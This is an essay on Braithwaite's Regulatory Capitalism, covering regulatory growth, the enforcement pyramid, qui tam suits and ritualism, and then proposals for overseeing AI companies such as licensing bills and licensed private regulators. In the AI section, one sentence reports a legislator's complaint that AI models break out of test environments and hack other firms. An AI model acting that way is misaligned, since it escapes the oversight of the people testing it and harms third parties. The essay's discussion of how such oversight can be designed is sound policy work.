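# John Braithwaite's Regulatory Capitalism and the oversight of AI companies

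## Why markets and regulation grew together

Regulatory capitalism is an economic order in which markets and the regulation of markets expand together. Since 1980, markets have spread, but so have rules and the bodies that write and enforce them, many of which belong to no government. This differs from the more familiar account of the period, in which governments sold their industries, lifted controls on business and let markets take over. In *Regulatory Capitalism*, Braithwaite (2008) tried to explain why markets and regulation grew together and how people might make the result work better.

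John Braithwaite is an Australian criminologist who founded the Regulatory Institutions Network (RegNet), a research centre at the Australian National University. Before writing *Regulatory Capitalism*, he had spent about twenty-five years studying how officials deal with drug companies, coal mines, nursing homes and tax advisers. Other scholars knew him best for the "regulatory pyramid", in which inspectors try persuasion first and escalate only when it fails. The book predates today's large AI companies, so any conclusions about them drawn from it are inferences.

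In Braithwaite's account, states provide goods and services, distribute them, and regulate, which means steering the flow of events. A ministry is a provider when it runs a railway and a regulator when it licenses private train companies and inspects their track. Private bodies can also regulate under this definition, as when a rating agency or a large retailer sets standards for other firms and gives them strong reason to comply. Regulation is hybrid when public and private bodies share the work of making, monitoring or enforcing rules.

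The political scientists David Levi-Faur and Jacint Jordana coined the term "regulatory capitalism". *The Diffusion of Regulatory Capitalism in Latin America* (Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2005), an early use of the term, covers the new agencies of nineteen countries. Until then Braithwaite had written of a "regulatory state", which runs fewer things and supervises more of them. He dropped that phrase because it kept the state at the centre, when he thought non-state regulation was growing even faster and states were themselves subject to much of it. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott (2017) thinks the change was smaller than it looks. Scott had once criticised Braithwaite for overrating the state, but withdrew the criticism after rereading him and finding that the earlier work already gave firms and campaign groups a large part, which most readers had overlooked.

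Levi-Faur (2017), in *Regulatory capitalism*, adds another reason for the term. As well as restraining an existing economy, regulation can create parts of it, because some rules create the thing they govern, as the rules of chess create chess. Without patent law there are no patents to sell, so the idea of a patent market without regulation makes little sense.

The liberal economy of the nineteenth century was mostly too scattered for inspectors to reach. It gave way to what Braithwaite calls the provider state, in which governments themselves ran railways, utilities, hospitals and steelworks. Regulatory capitalism followed in the 1970s. Braithwaite avoids the term "welfare state" for the middle period because those states provided much besides welfare, and because welfare spending in rich countries did not fall when the period ended.

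### Counting regulatory agencies

Jordana and Levi-Faur provide the best data behind the idea. They recorded when autonomous regulators appeared in 16 sectors in each of 49 countries, which makes 784 niches that a regulator could fill. Levi-Faur reports in the foreword to Braithwaite's book that governments created fewer than five such agencies a year from the 1960s to the 1980s and more than 20 a year from the 1990s to 2002, with a peak of almost 40 a year between 1994 and 1996. By the end of 2002, about 60 per cent of the niches had a regulator.

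Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín (2011), in *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, later published a revised count covering 15 sectors in 48 countries up to 2007. Atanasov (2013), who reviewed the study in a Bulgarian economics journal, reports that it again showed fewer than five new agencies a year until the 1980s, then more than 15 a year from the 1990s to 2002. By the end of 2007, about 73 per cent of the possible combinations of sector and country had a regulator. The researchers found many mergers and name changes, but almost no outright closures.

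The researchers counted only separate organisations whose job was regulation, but they did not measure how independent these agencies were. If an agency covered three sectors, they counted it three times. The sample also leaves out most of Asia and Africa, which weakens any claim that the pattern is global. *Agency proliferation and the globalization of the regulatory state* (Jordana, Fernández i Marín and Bianculli, 2018) presents a wider data set, with 799 agencies in 115 countries. A count of public agencies does not measure private regulators. Braithwaite claims that these grew even faster, but he supports this with cases rather than a series of numbers.

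The lack of a measure of independence looks more serious now than it did then. *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?* (Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban, 2025) describes populist governments that bring agencies under direct political control. Its examples include Donald Trump's executive orders requiring White House review of American agencies' decisions, and comparable moves in Hungary, Poland, Brazil and Turkey. In the paper's account, these expert bodies never gained enough public support for people to defend them. This method of counting would not detect such a loss of independence, because an agency that starts taking orders from a president still counts as an agency.

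### Was deregulation a myth?

Neoliberalism in practice would mean privatization, deregulation and a smaller public sphere. Braithwaite calls the story of its victory a fairytale. He accepts that politicians promoted it and that privatization happened, but he argues that regulation grew anyway, even in the two countries whose politicians promoted neoliberalism most loudly.

Braithwaite's main case is the United States under Ronald Reagan. In its first two years, the Reagan administration was zealous about cutting rules. By the end of the first term, the federal agencies that regulate business were growing again in budget, staff and severity, and real spending on business regulation rose 10 per cent over the Reagan years. Environmental deregulation proved so unpopular that Anne Gorsuch, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, was out of office by early 1983. Looser financial rules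 led to the collapse of many savings and loan institutions, which cost taxpayers more than $200 billion. An account from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organisation, similarly describes regulatory growth levelling off briefly in the 1980s and then picking up again.

Braithwaite also cites a 42 per cent rise in federal regulatory staff between 2001 and 2005, gives the number 242,473, and admits that 56,000 of the new posts were airport screeners. The larger number must be the whole workforce rather than the increase, since the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, puts the budgeted total for 2009 at 263,989. A 42 per cent rise to 242,473 means about 72,000 new posts, more than three-quarters of them for screeners. Without the screeners, the rise is about 9 per cent, which is still growth but not strong evidence about the regulation of business.

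Britain is the clearer case, because privatization itself produced the regulators there. Britain created regulators for telecommunications in 1984, gas in 1986, electricity in 1989, water in 1990 and rail in 1993. When Margaret Thatcher's government moved nursing-home beds into private hands, about 200 small inspectorates appeared in the district health authorities. Once a state has sold its telephone company, it can no longer give the company orders as its owner, so it needs another way to get what it wants.

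Calling deregulation a "myth" is still too strong for some industries. Dudley (2021) also finds a century of growth in American agencies, budgets and rules, but counts the economic deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s among four milestones in holding those agencies to account. The United States did remove controls on prices and market entry in industries such as airlines and trucking, even as other kinds of rules multiplied.

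Braithwaite concedes that the view he is attacking, that markets need no regulation, may be one that hardly anyone holds. Even Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the period, came to say that the rule of law was probably more basic than privatization, and no government carried out the more radical proposals to abolish antitrust law. Braithwaite answers that there may now be some agreement on regulatory capitalism, but that it is limited. People who accept strong markets and a strong state still disagree about how to regulate the markets and who should get the proceeds.

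Others think Braithwaite gave up the word "neoliberalism" too soon. *Can Neoliberalism Be Reformed?*, an essay published by Social Europe during Trump's first presidency, grants that neoliberal governments routinely accept regulation and public spending, but argues that they do so reluctantly and still default to the smallest government they can get. It cites the British Conservatives' 2014 announcement that they would return public spending to 1930s levels, and the Trump administration's first steps to undo the bank rules that followed the 2008 crash. Historians also disagree about the label. *The Neoliberal Age?*, by Davies, Jackson and Sutcliffe-Braithwaite, calls it highly controversial as a frame for Britain since the 1970s.

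I think the two sides are addressing different questions, one about what such governments want and the other about what they end up with. Staffing figures cannot settle the first question, nor can a minister's speech settle the second.

Some of the apparent growth in regulation may also come from a broader use of the word. *Market in the Theory of Regulation* traces a shift in its meaning through Braithwaite's own work, and notes that British legal scholars before the late 1970s would not have applied it to much of what it covers today. This objection does not affect the agency count, which uses a single test throughout, but it applies at least partly to the claims about private regulators. Braithwaite replies that the wide definition is useful because nobody can understand a modern corporation without seeing it as both regulated and a regulator of others.

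### How large companies and regulation produce each other

Braithwaite explains the joint growth of markets and regulation as a loop, which he starts in the United States in the 1880s. Farmers feared the trusts, the large combinations of companies in railroads, oil and steel. They also distrusted a strong central state, so the country set out to break up the trusts instead of nationalising them. In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, almost unanimously.

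American antitrust law encouraged mergers, which its supporters had not intended. Courts treated cartels, in which separate firms agree to restrain competition, more harshly than single firms that had grown large by merger. After 1899, company lawyers advised clients to drop cartel agreements and consolidate into one enterprise, and a wave of mergers followed. The merged firms could pay for large plants, national distribution and professional managers. Braithwaite, following the business historians Alfred Chandler and Tony Freyer, thinks this put American industry ahead of Britain's family firms for half a century. Other countries copied the model much later. The world had barely 20 competition authorities in the 1980s and about 100 when he wrote.

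Antitrust cannot be the only cause. Thousands of strangers could not own one company until there were markets in shares and bonds, which Braithwaite traces to an earlier trade in government debt. He also judges that Germany, whose courts guided cartels, did better than Britain.

Large firms made regulation practicable. One workplace with sixty workers is easier to inspect than ten with six each. Nineteenth-century inspectors did well where danger was concentrated, as in mines, ships and big factories, and badly almost everywhere else. Large firms also made tax easier to collect. Of the 4.71 million American corporations in 1997, only 9,017 had assets of $250 million or more, and that fifth of one per cent paid 78 per cent of the corporate tax. Large employers also withhold income tax from their workers' wages. They gain nothing by cheating, and the tax office can watch one payroll instead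 of a thousand workers. Braithwaite concludes more generally that a duty should fall on a gatekeeper who does not profit from letting others break the rules. The tax revenue funded first the provider state and then the regulators.

The power of these companies also increased demand for control over them. Braithwaite gives the small example of prisons in Australia, where privatization created pressure to regulate the state as well. American corporations came to own several prisons there in the 1990s, and the government needed someone to check that they kept to their contracts and the country's human rights obligations. Prisoners' advocates then pointed out that some state prisons were worse, and asked for inspections and public reports there too. The companies also lobbied for this because they wanted state prisons to face the same rules.

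Finally, established firms came to favor some of the rules. A nursing-home chain can spread the cost of compliance over many homes, unlike a family business. When American standards tightened, chains took over the customers of small operators that went out of business. Large firms therefore often lobby for requirements that they can meet more easily than their smaller rivals. Such rules make large firms larger, so regulation and the growth of large firms reinforce each other.

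Some evidence supports each link, but it comes from different industries, countries and decades, and nobody has tested the loop as a whole. The last link also suggests that the growth of regulation is not necessarily a victory for the public, because a strict and popular rule can still suit incumbents very well.

### Regulators outside the state

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster eventually brought down the company. The other big chemical producers responded with Responsible Care, a worldwide scheme of self-regulation meant to prevent another accident that might ruin one of them and damage the reputations of the rest.

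Braithwaite sees multinationals as a useful target for regulation, even though he accepts that small local firms with poor standards pose most chemical risks. Nearly every small chemical firm buys from a multinational or sells to one, and when something goes wrong, the victims sue the multinational because it is rich and well known. The multinational therefore has a reason to police firms it does not own. The Responsible Care scheme makes this a duty by requiring members to look after their chemicals up and down the supply chain. In a poor country with few inspectors, this can make a foreign corporation the main regulator of the local industry. State officials can also rely on the scheme, since its members may know more than they do about where new risks are emerging, and regulation then becomes a hybrid of state and private oversight.

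Braithwaite describes an incentive here, but he gives no figures on whether accidents fell. He acknowledges that people still debate how well such partnerships work.

Other private regulators use financial pressure. Rating agencies such as Moody's downgrade firms with a record of sloppy risk management, which makes borrowing more expensive, and insurers charge them more. British banks read government inspection reports on a care home before lending to it, and sometimes refuse to lend until the home has fixed its problems. The Forest Stewardship Council relies on customers instead. It certifies that timber comes from well-managed forests, and European retailers ask their furniture suppliers for the certificate.

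Companies also regulate states. Rating agencies grade governments' debt. In many developing countries, the four biggest accounting firms effectively set the national accounting standards, and some governments have hired a Swiss company, Société Générale de Surveillance, to collect their customs duties. Telecommunications companies work hard to get their executives to chair the technical committees of the International Telecommunication Union, whose rules states must follow if they want their networks to connect. Braithwaite adds that nine out of ten states have a GDP smaller than the annual sales of many corporations. This comparison exaggerates the corporations' relative size, because sales include the cost of what a firm buys from other firms, while GDP excludes such costs.

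### Spurts after scandals and crashes

This growth came in spurts, most of them unrelated to the state of the economy. Legislatures and newspapers can attend to only a few problems at a time, so the supporters and opponents of a new rule stay deadlocked for long stretches. Reformers learn to keep their proposals ready until a relevant disaster occurs, such as a terrible fire for fire-safety campaigners or an oil tanker running aground for environmentalists.

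In finance, the disaster that prompts regulation is usually a crash. The legal scholar Larry Ribstein, whose work Braithwaite uses, argued that while prices rise, investors see no need for new rules, and the firms that would have to obey them have enough influence to block them. After a crash, marginal firms lose the money and allies they need to resist, the public turns on the rich, and established businesses decide that new rules might restore confidence. Stuart Banner, another scholar Braithwaite cites, found that every English securities regulation of the eighteenth century, and every serious proposal for one, came straight after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed its first significant securities rules after the crash of 1792, federal law followed the crash of 1929, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. In the four waves of tax avoidance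 that Braithwaite studied in Australia and the United States, however, the authorities moved against the schemes before the stock market fell.

Hasty reform tends to be poor reform, because legislators want to be seen doing something and write rules against the last scandal. The people subject to the rules then look for ways around them. According to Braithwaite, their favourite way in the 1990s was to use derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Traders used them to get round securities law, rating agencies, auditors, company boards and sometimes their own managers. Tighter rules on one kind of deal made another kind more attractive, and the next crash brought more rules.

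The financial crisis of 2008, the year the book came out, is a fair test of Braithwaite's account. The pattern he described held up well, as tougher bank rules followed the crash and by 2017 a new American administration had begun to undo them. He did less well on credit derivatives, which let a bank pass on the risk that its borrowers will default. He had written that in sophisticated markets they did far more than state supervision to reduce the danger of a general banking collapse. But he had also warned that banks were using them to shift risk onto insurers that nobody regulated as lenders, and in September 2008 the United States government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that had sold such contracts on an enormous scale.

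## How a state can govern firms that outmatch it

The banks that traded derivatives understood their contracts better than their government supervisors did. Regulators of large companies often face this problem, because the companies have more money, better lawyers and more knowledge of their own business. Braithwaite, who does not expect the state to match them, wants it to make firms do much of their own regulating and to enlist other people who know or control things that officials do not.

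### The regulatory pyramid

In the 1980s, one side of the debate on regulation thought business people understand only profit and loss, so regulators must punish every breach. The other side thought most business people are responsible citizens who will listen to reason. Ian Ayres and Braithwaite argued in 1992 that both sides were right some of the time, and that either policy does damage when a regulator applies it to everyone. Punishment can destroy the goodwill of a firm that meant to comply, while cynical firms take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, responsive regulation, a regulator uses the pyramid to decide when to persuade and when to punish.

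One example of a regulatory pyramid has six levels. An inspector who finds a breach begins by talking with the managers about what went wrong, whom it harmed and how they will put it right. If they do nothing, the regulator sends a warning letter. A civil penalty comes next, then a criminal one. If the company still refuses to comply, the regulator suspends its licence and finally revokes it, which Braithwaite compares to capital punishment. Once the company reforms, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

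Braithwaite would normally start at the bottom rung, with a conversation, however serious the offence, even when the operator of a nuclear plant has flouted safety rules and put thousands of lives at risk. Talk costs less than prosecution, and people are more likely to obey a regulator who treated them fairly before turning to force. Talking may also reveal why the firm broke the rule. A fine may work on a manager who cut corners to save money, but it won't work on one who lacks the engineering knowledge to run a reactor, so the regulator has to get that person out of the job or close the plant.

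This presumption does not hold when waiting is too dangerous. In Braithwaite's example, the police may have to shoot a man who has killed one hostage and is threatening to kill another. Braithwaite also accepts that a regulator should sometimes start with a harsh measure, if that will probably require less force overall than a series of milder ones that fail.

The lower rungs work only if firms believe the regulator will use the upper ones. A regulator that tries to punish everybody soon runs out of staff, and experienced offenders learn how little they risk. One that prosecutes only the few firms that refuse to cooperate has enough staff to see those cases through. If the other firms believe it will, most find it cheaper to fix the problem and compensate the victims themselves. The inspector should still keep the threat in the background, because managers who hear it too early start thinking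 about protecting themselves instead of about the people they have harmed.

To support starting with an appeal to conscience, Braithwaite cites research in which Paternoster and Simpson asked MBA students whether they would commit four kinds of corporate crime. Among students who held a personal moral code, the code predicted their answers better than the threat of sanctions did, though the threat also mattered. Students' stated intentions are weak evidence of how executives act under pressure.

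Scott points out that regulators also need measures between the mildest and the harshest. A regulator that can only warn a firm or shut it down has a "broken pyramid", because closure is too drastic for most breaches and the firm knows it. Ireland's 2007 consumer protection law fills the gap with compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments, all short of prosecution. Lawyers worry that two firms can commit the same breach and get different treatment. Scott replies that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and how they apply them. This makes the treatment predictable, though still unequal.

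### The deterrence trap

Fines have a limit that the legal scholar John Coffee called the deterrence trap. Suppose a company can save $500 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out. On average, the company will pay only a tenth of the fine, so if it cares only about money, it will skip the test unless the fine exceeds $5 billion. But if the company is worth $2 billion, even a fine that took everything it owned would cost it only $200 million on average, less than the $500 million it would save.

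A state can threaten a company with penalties other than fines, which is why licence suspension and revocation stand above fines in the pyramid. But if the public depends on what the company makes, closing it would also hurt the public, so the company may doubt that any government would do it.

The regulator can also make detection more likely. If it had a 50% chance of discovering the skipped test, any fine above $1 billion would be enough. The people most likely to know about the test work for the company, and they usually have good reasons to keep quiet.

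### Paying insiders to sue

In a qui tam suit, a private person enforces public law and keeps a share of what the court recovers. The method dates from thirteenth-century England, where the Crown had hardly any investigators. Bounty hunters abused it by fabricating evidence, and England abolished it in 1951. In the United States, the False Claims Act of 1863 allowed such suits against contractors who cheated the Union Army. That law also fell into disuse after abuses, until Congress amended it in 1986 to give public prosecutors more control over private ones.

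The whistleblower, usually an insider, files the suit under seal, so it stays secret from the public and the accused company while the government decides whether to join. If the government joins and wins, the whistleblower gets 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery. If it stays out, the whistleblower can proceed alone and keep 25 to 30 per cent of any recovery. On a recovery of $30 million, the share is $4.5–7.5 million with the government and $7.5–9 million without it. Braithwaite gives $3–6 million for a case the government joins, which does not match his own percentages.

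The reward has to be large because whistleblowers often lose their careers. Other firms in the industry may refuse to hire them, and in one survey of 90 whistleblowers, 82 per cent reported harassment by superiors. Only the first person to file can collect, so an insider who hesitates may lose the money to a colleague.

The case of Michael Lissack, a managing director at the investment bank Smith Barney, shows how far officials can fall behind firms. He spent 18 months anonymously trying to explain a fraud called yield burning to officials who had never come across it. He then filed a qui tam suit, and 30 banks settled for $200 million.

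Braithwaite's main comparison, taken from the legal scholar Pamela Bucy, is between qui tam suits under the False Claims Act and suits that private citizens brought under American environmental laws. From 1988 to 2000, the qui tam suits produced judgments of $3.9 billion. The environmental suits produced $16.6 million, less than 0.5 per cent as much. Bucy argues that the environmental laws gave insiders no reason to come forward and good lawyers little reason to take the cases. The dollar figures exaggerate the difference in usefulness, since many environmental suits aim to stop pollution rather than win money. But there were also about six times as many qui tam suits each year.

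Use of the method has kept growing. The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments and 1,297 new qui tam suits for the year to September 2025, both records. Settlements and judgments since 1986 total more than $85 billion. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) attributes over $5.3 billion of the year's total to whistleblowers' suits. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes large judgments under appeal, among them one of $1.6 billion against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson. The government may therefore never collect the full amount.

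Braithwaite expected the government to join most of the good cases, because it would be embarrassed if a whistleblower won one it had turned down. He also expected its refusals to discourage weak cases. *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025*, an article by Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that handles such cases, reports that 43 per cent of the year's qui tam (whistleblower) money came from cases the government had not joined. One huge verdict can shift that percentage a lot, but the figure suggests that whistleblowers do more on their own than he expected.

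The False Claims Act covers only fraud against the government, and it excludes tax fraud. It would normally not cover a company that skips a safety test on a product for private customers. Braithwaite wants similar suits for environmental, labour, competition and tax law. The Act also triples the damages, but this only partly helps with the deterrence trap, because a penalty of three times the gain deters a calculating firm only if its chance of getting caught is better than one in three.

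Qui tam suits have also met a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a whistleblower's case, Zafirov, ruling that anyone who sues on behalf of the United States exercises executive power and must be properly appointed. The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Braithwaite had considered a related objection, that a court upsets the separation of powers when it backs a private prosecutor against the public one. He replied that no branch of government should be free to misuse its power without interference from the others. This is an argument for having such suits, but it does not settle whether the US Constitution permits them.

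### When firms and regulators are weak

Bounties attract people to cases against rich defendants, but Fiona Haines, a critic of responsive regulation whom Braithwaite takes seriously, is concerned with small firms. A chemicals multinational can run an elaborate safety system, but the hundreds of small firms around it cannot afford one. Inspectors also cannot visit them all often enough to move up and down a pyramid, which takes repeated meetings. Braithwaite admits he has no fully satisfactory answer. He suggests making large firms responsible for their trading partners, as Responsible Care does, and requiring them to help the weaker ones improve.

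Peter Drahos, who has often written with Braithwaite, proposed what Braithwaite calls networked escalation. A regulator that lacks the means to impose heavier penalties brings in more and stronger partners until the firm complies. A securities regulator in a poor country might get a multinational accounting firm to report on a client's compliance and then check that the client fixes the problems. An aviation authority might ask its American counterpart for help against an airline that ignores safety standards.

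British care homes provide the best evidence that this can work. Their inspectors had weak legal powers and little money, yet Braithwaite and his colleagues found that they improved the homes a good deal. By publishing their reports online, the inspectors enlisted banks that check such reports before lending. Lenders have their own reasons to avoid a badly run business, so the inspectors did not have to win a court case or give the banks orders. Partners with no such interest will be harder to recruit. An accounting firm, for example, may not want to upset a paying client.

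Jennifer Wood and Clifford Shearing, who study policing, object that a pyramid encourages officials to look for a heavier penalty when they should first look for someone else who can help. Shearing describes a factory where workers kept stealing tools. Instead of punishing them, the factory set up a library where they could borrow any tool they wanted if they returned it soon, and the workers returned what they borrowed.

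Braithwaite accepts the criticism, and he and Leah Dunn saw something similar among Portuguese riot police in Timor-Leste in 2006. The unit had powerful weapons, but its officers also treated the wounded on both sides of a gang fight and brought in a nun, who was loved by both gangs, to reason with their leaders. The unit is an awkward model because Australian police who worked alongside it accused it of beating people after arrest.

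### When procedures replace the goal

Inspections and audits achieve little if everyone follows the required procedures but loses sight of their purpose. Braithwaite calls this regulatory ritualism. In nursing homes, for example, staff have to turn residents who cannot move themselves, to prevent pressure sores. A 2003 study by Bates-Jensen and colleagues found records of a turn every two hours for 95 per cent of the residents at risk, but the researchers observed that staff did not move 78 per cent of residents even every three hours.

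Braithwaite blames politics for much of this. After a scandal, politicians who would prefer less regulation can satisfy voters with rules that look tough and change little. Rules also multiply because industry and campaigners both ask for them. A nursing home that fails an inspection complains that the standard is vague and unfair. Campaigners complain that it is too vague to enforce, so the legislature splits it into several narrower ones.

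By 1986 American nursing homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards, plus state standards, and inspectors tended to cite the same few. Australia had 31 broad standards, and its inspectors agreed far more often about whether a home complied. This undermines the main argument for detailed rules, that they make inspectors consistent, although it doesn't prove that the Australian inspectors were right.

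Besides fewer and broader standards, Braithwaite recommends a legal duty on firms to improve each year on the outcomes that matter. He also recommends meta-regulation, in which the state regulates how a firm regulates itself. The firm writes its own safety rules, monitors the results and pays for an independent audit, and the regulator checks that it does so honestly. If the audits are public, campaigners and rival auditors who want the firm's business can find the bad ones.

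Braithwaite's most encouraging case concerns nursing home residents whom staff tied to beds and wheelchairs. Inspectors used to accept this whenever a doctor had signed an order. Then a campaign group, the National Citizens' Coalition for Nursing Home Reform, publicised homes that managed without restraints, and inspectors began asking whether staff had looked for another solution. In the late 1980s, American homes regularly restrained 42 per cent of residents; by 2006 the figure was below 4 per cent. The decline probably had other causes too, since it was national and took nearly two decades, but the case does show that regulators can abandon a ritual such as accepting a doctor's signature.

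In 2024 Braithwaite put more emphasis on inspectors who visit workplaces. He thinks regulators have moved too many staff to head office to analyse risks and audit documents. He sees much better evidence for inspection than for desk audits or regulation by algorithm. Workers will sometimes tell a visiting inspector where to look, and a desk audit gives them no chance to do so. He would also station inspectors permanently at the most dangerous sites. In the 1970s the United States did this at the 78 mines with the worst accident rates, and their rates then fell below the average. Chance alone usually moves the worst performers back toward the average, but it would not normally take them past it.

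### Open source as a check on monopoly

Some firms are powerful mainly because they own knowledge that others need. In a chapter with Janet Hope and Dianne Nicol, Braithwaite argues that competitors can sometimes weaken such a firm more effectively than officials can. They think, for example, that programmers who gave away their work did more to restrain Microsoft than the competition cases it lost in Europe.

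An open-source licence gives every user the program's source code, the text that programmers read and write. Anyone may change the program and distribute the result, even in competition with its author. Some licences also stop people from using copyright to restrict how others use their improvements. A company that raises its prices or neglects its product then risks losing customers to a free alternative that it cannot buy and withdraw. Businesses contribute to share the cost of development, sell related services or undercut a rival.

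The chapter does not measure the effect of open source separately from that of the European cases. The last of those motives also means one giant can use open source against another. A free alternative limits what a monopolist can charge but does not make anyone's product safer.

For monopolies that rivals cannot work around, the three authors propose another pyramid. It starts with appeals to the owner's reputation and moves up to competition law and then compulsory licensing, in which a government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Governments rarely go that far because most fear that the United States would retaliate in trade negotiations on behalf of its companies.

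### Freedom from arbitrary power

Braithwaite judges these methods by the standard of freedom as non-domination, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. People are free in this sense when they are not subject to anyone's arbitrary power, whether a state's or a company's. A worker whose boss could dismiss her on a whim is not free, even if the boss is kind and never does.

Elections cannot provide this freedom on their own, because nobody elects the banks, auditors and campaign groups that do much of the regulating. People also need ways to challenge decisions and to take part in them. Braithwaite wants many separate centres of power, each strong enough to resist the others but unable to act alone. In a qui tam suit, for example, a court and a whistleblower can together defeat a company that has captured the government, while a court and a public prosecutor can protect an innocent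 company from a malicious whistleblower. By the same reasoning, a care home that loses a loan over a bad inspection report should have some way to contest the report.

Judged by this standard, regulatory capitalism is "a decidedly mixed bag". Braithwaite credits it with making markets larger and more competitive and with rescuing major economies from crashes. But it also distributes wealth ever more unequally, and poor people have little defence against those with the economic power to push them around. He does not say how to weigh these gains and losses. He does not expect more efficient markets to improve the balance by themselves, because they also produce harmful things more efficiently. He notes that pharmaceutical companies spread heroin around the world, just as they later spread drugs against HIV.

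## Four views on who should oversee AI companies

Braithwaite does not appear to have proposed any scheme for AI companies. In 2024 he criticised regulation by algorithm, but he meant software that regulators use, not the firms that build AI. Most people who now argue about these firms do not start from his book. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant on information technology, is a partial exception, because his account of regulating AI includes the regulatory pyramid. But Clarke treats the pyramid as a twentieth-century design, and thinks many newer forms of regulation reflect the power of companies to resist control. So where a proposal resembles Braithwaite's theory, the comparison is usually an inference.

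The proposals differ over who should decide whether a dangerous model goes ahead. Some people would give the decision to a public agency, others to government-licensed private regulators, and others mostly to the companies, under public supervision. A fourth group thinks each of these arrangements would make the companies stronger.

### A public regulator that can block models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the standard case for regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model may turn out to have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect. Once it is in use, the developer may be unable to stop people from misusing it, and if someone steals or publishes it, copies can spread beyond anyone's control. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore act too late. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty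 on developers to register and report, and an authority with power to enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. It described self-regulation as a useful start that would not be enough.

Those authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI was publicly asking for licensing that year, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. The federal government later turned against such controls because it feared they would slow the industry, and it opposed states' own attempts to regulate frontier models.

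By December 2026 Congress was again considering licensing, and its sponsors argued for it mainly from experience. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Celeste Maloy, the one Republican among the sponsors, argues more mildly that developers should have to show they have done the necessary work before a powerful system goes into wide use.

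*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to releases that Targeted News Service carried.

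| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

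The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before customers got it. The earlier test matters because an unreleased model can still do research or reach outside systems. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep a given amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. They consider the Act's main weakness to be its timing, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

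An emergency order belongs near the top of Braithwaite's pyramid. Licensing fits his theory less well, because it holds every developer to the same requirements, however well it has behaved, whereas he would normally start with a conversation. He makes an exception when waiting is too dangerous, and supporters of licensing think frontier AI is such a case.

The power to block a model also avoids part of the deterrence trap. A government may not dare to close a company that the public relies on, but nobody yet relies on an unreleased model, so the threat to block it is easier to believe. The power loses this advantage once millions of people use the model at work. The resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act are closer still to Braithwaite's approach, since he praised the permanent inspectors at America's most dangerous mines. Those inspectors went to mines with known accident records, whereas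 AI evaluators would have to look for dangers that may never have caused an accident.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that a public agency could keep up with AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. They think AI will need new methods of oversight, many of which will themselves use AI, and that governments are bad at inventing such methods. In their view, even if an agency could hire top engineers, it would not give those engineers the money or the incentives to take risks.

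Hadfield and Clark do not want to leave the job to industry either. In the nineteenth century, engineers could write safety standards for steam boilers without much public debate, because everybody agreed that boilers on riverboats should not explode. There is no such agreement on what makes a hiring program fair. Yet governments have left many such questions to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of employees of the companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

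A regulatory market would separate the public's choice of goals from the technical work of reaching them. Hadfield and Clark explain this with the risk that someone could use a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets the outcome. Here it would want high confidence that attackers using the best known methods cannot get a model to help them make certain toxins.
2. Private firms that test models by attacking them apply for a licence. A public panel of experts decides whether each firm's methods would achieve the outcome.
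3. By a fixed date, every frontier developer has to sign a contract with one of the licensed firms and pay its fees.
4. The private regulator tests the developer's models and sets requirements. With the government's authorisation, it can also collect fines.
5. The government keeps checking the results. If a private regulator does poorly, the government can put conditions on its licence, suspend it or take it away.

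The licence at risk therefore belongs to the private regulator, not to the AI company. A developer can also switch regulators, and Hadfield and Clark want this to be easy so that regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They do not want regulators to compete on how much safety they provide, since the government is supposed to hold all of them to the same outcome.

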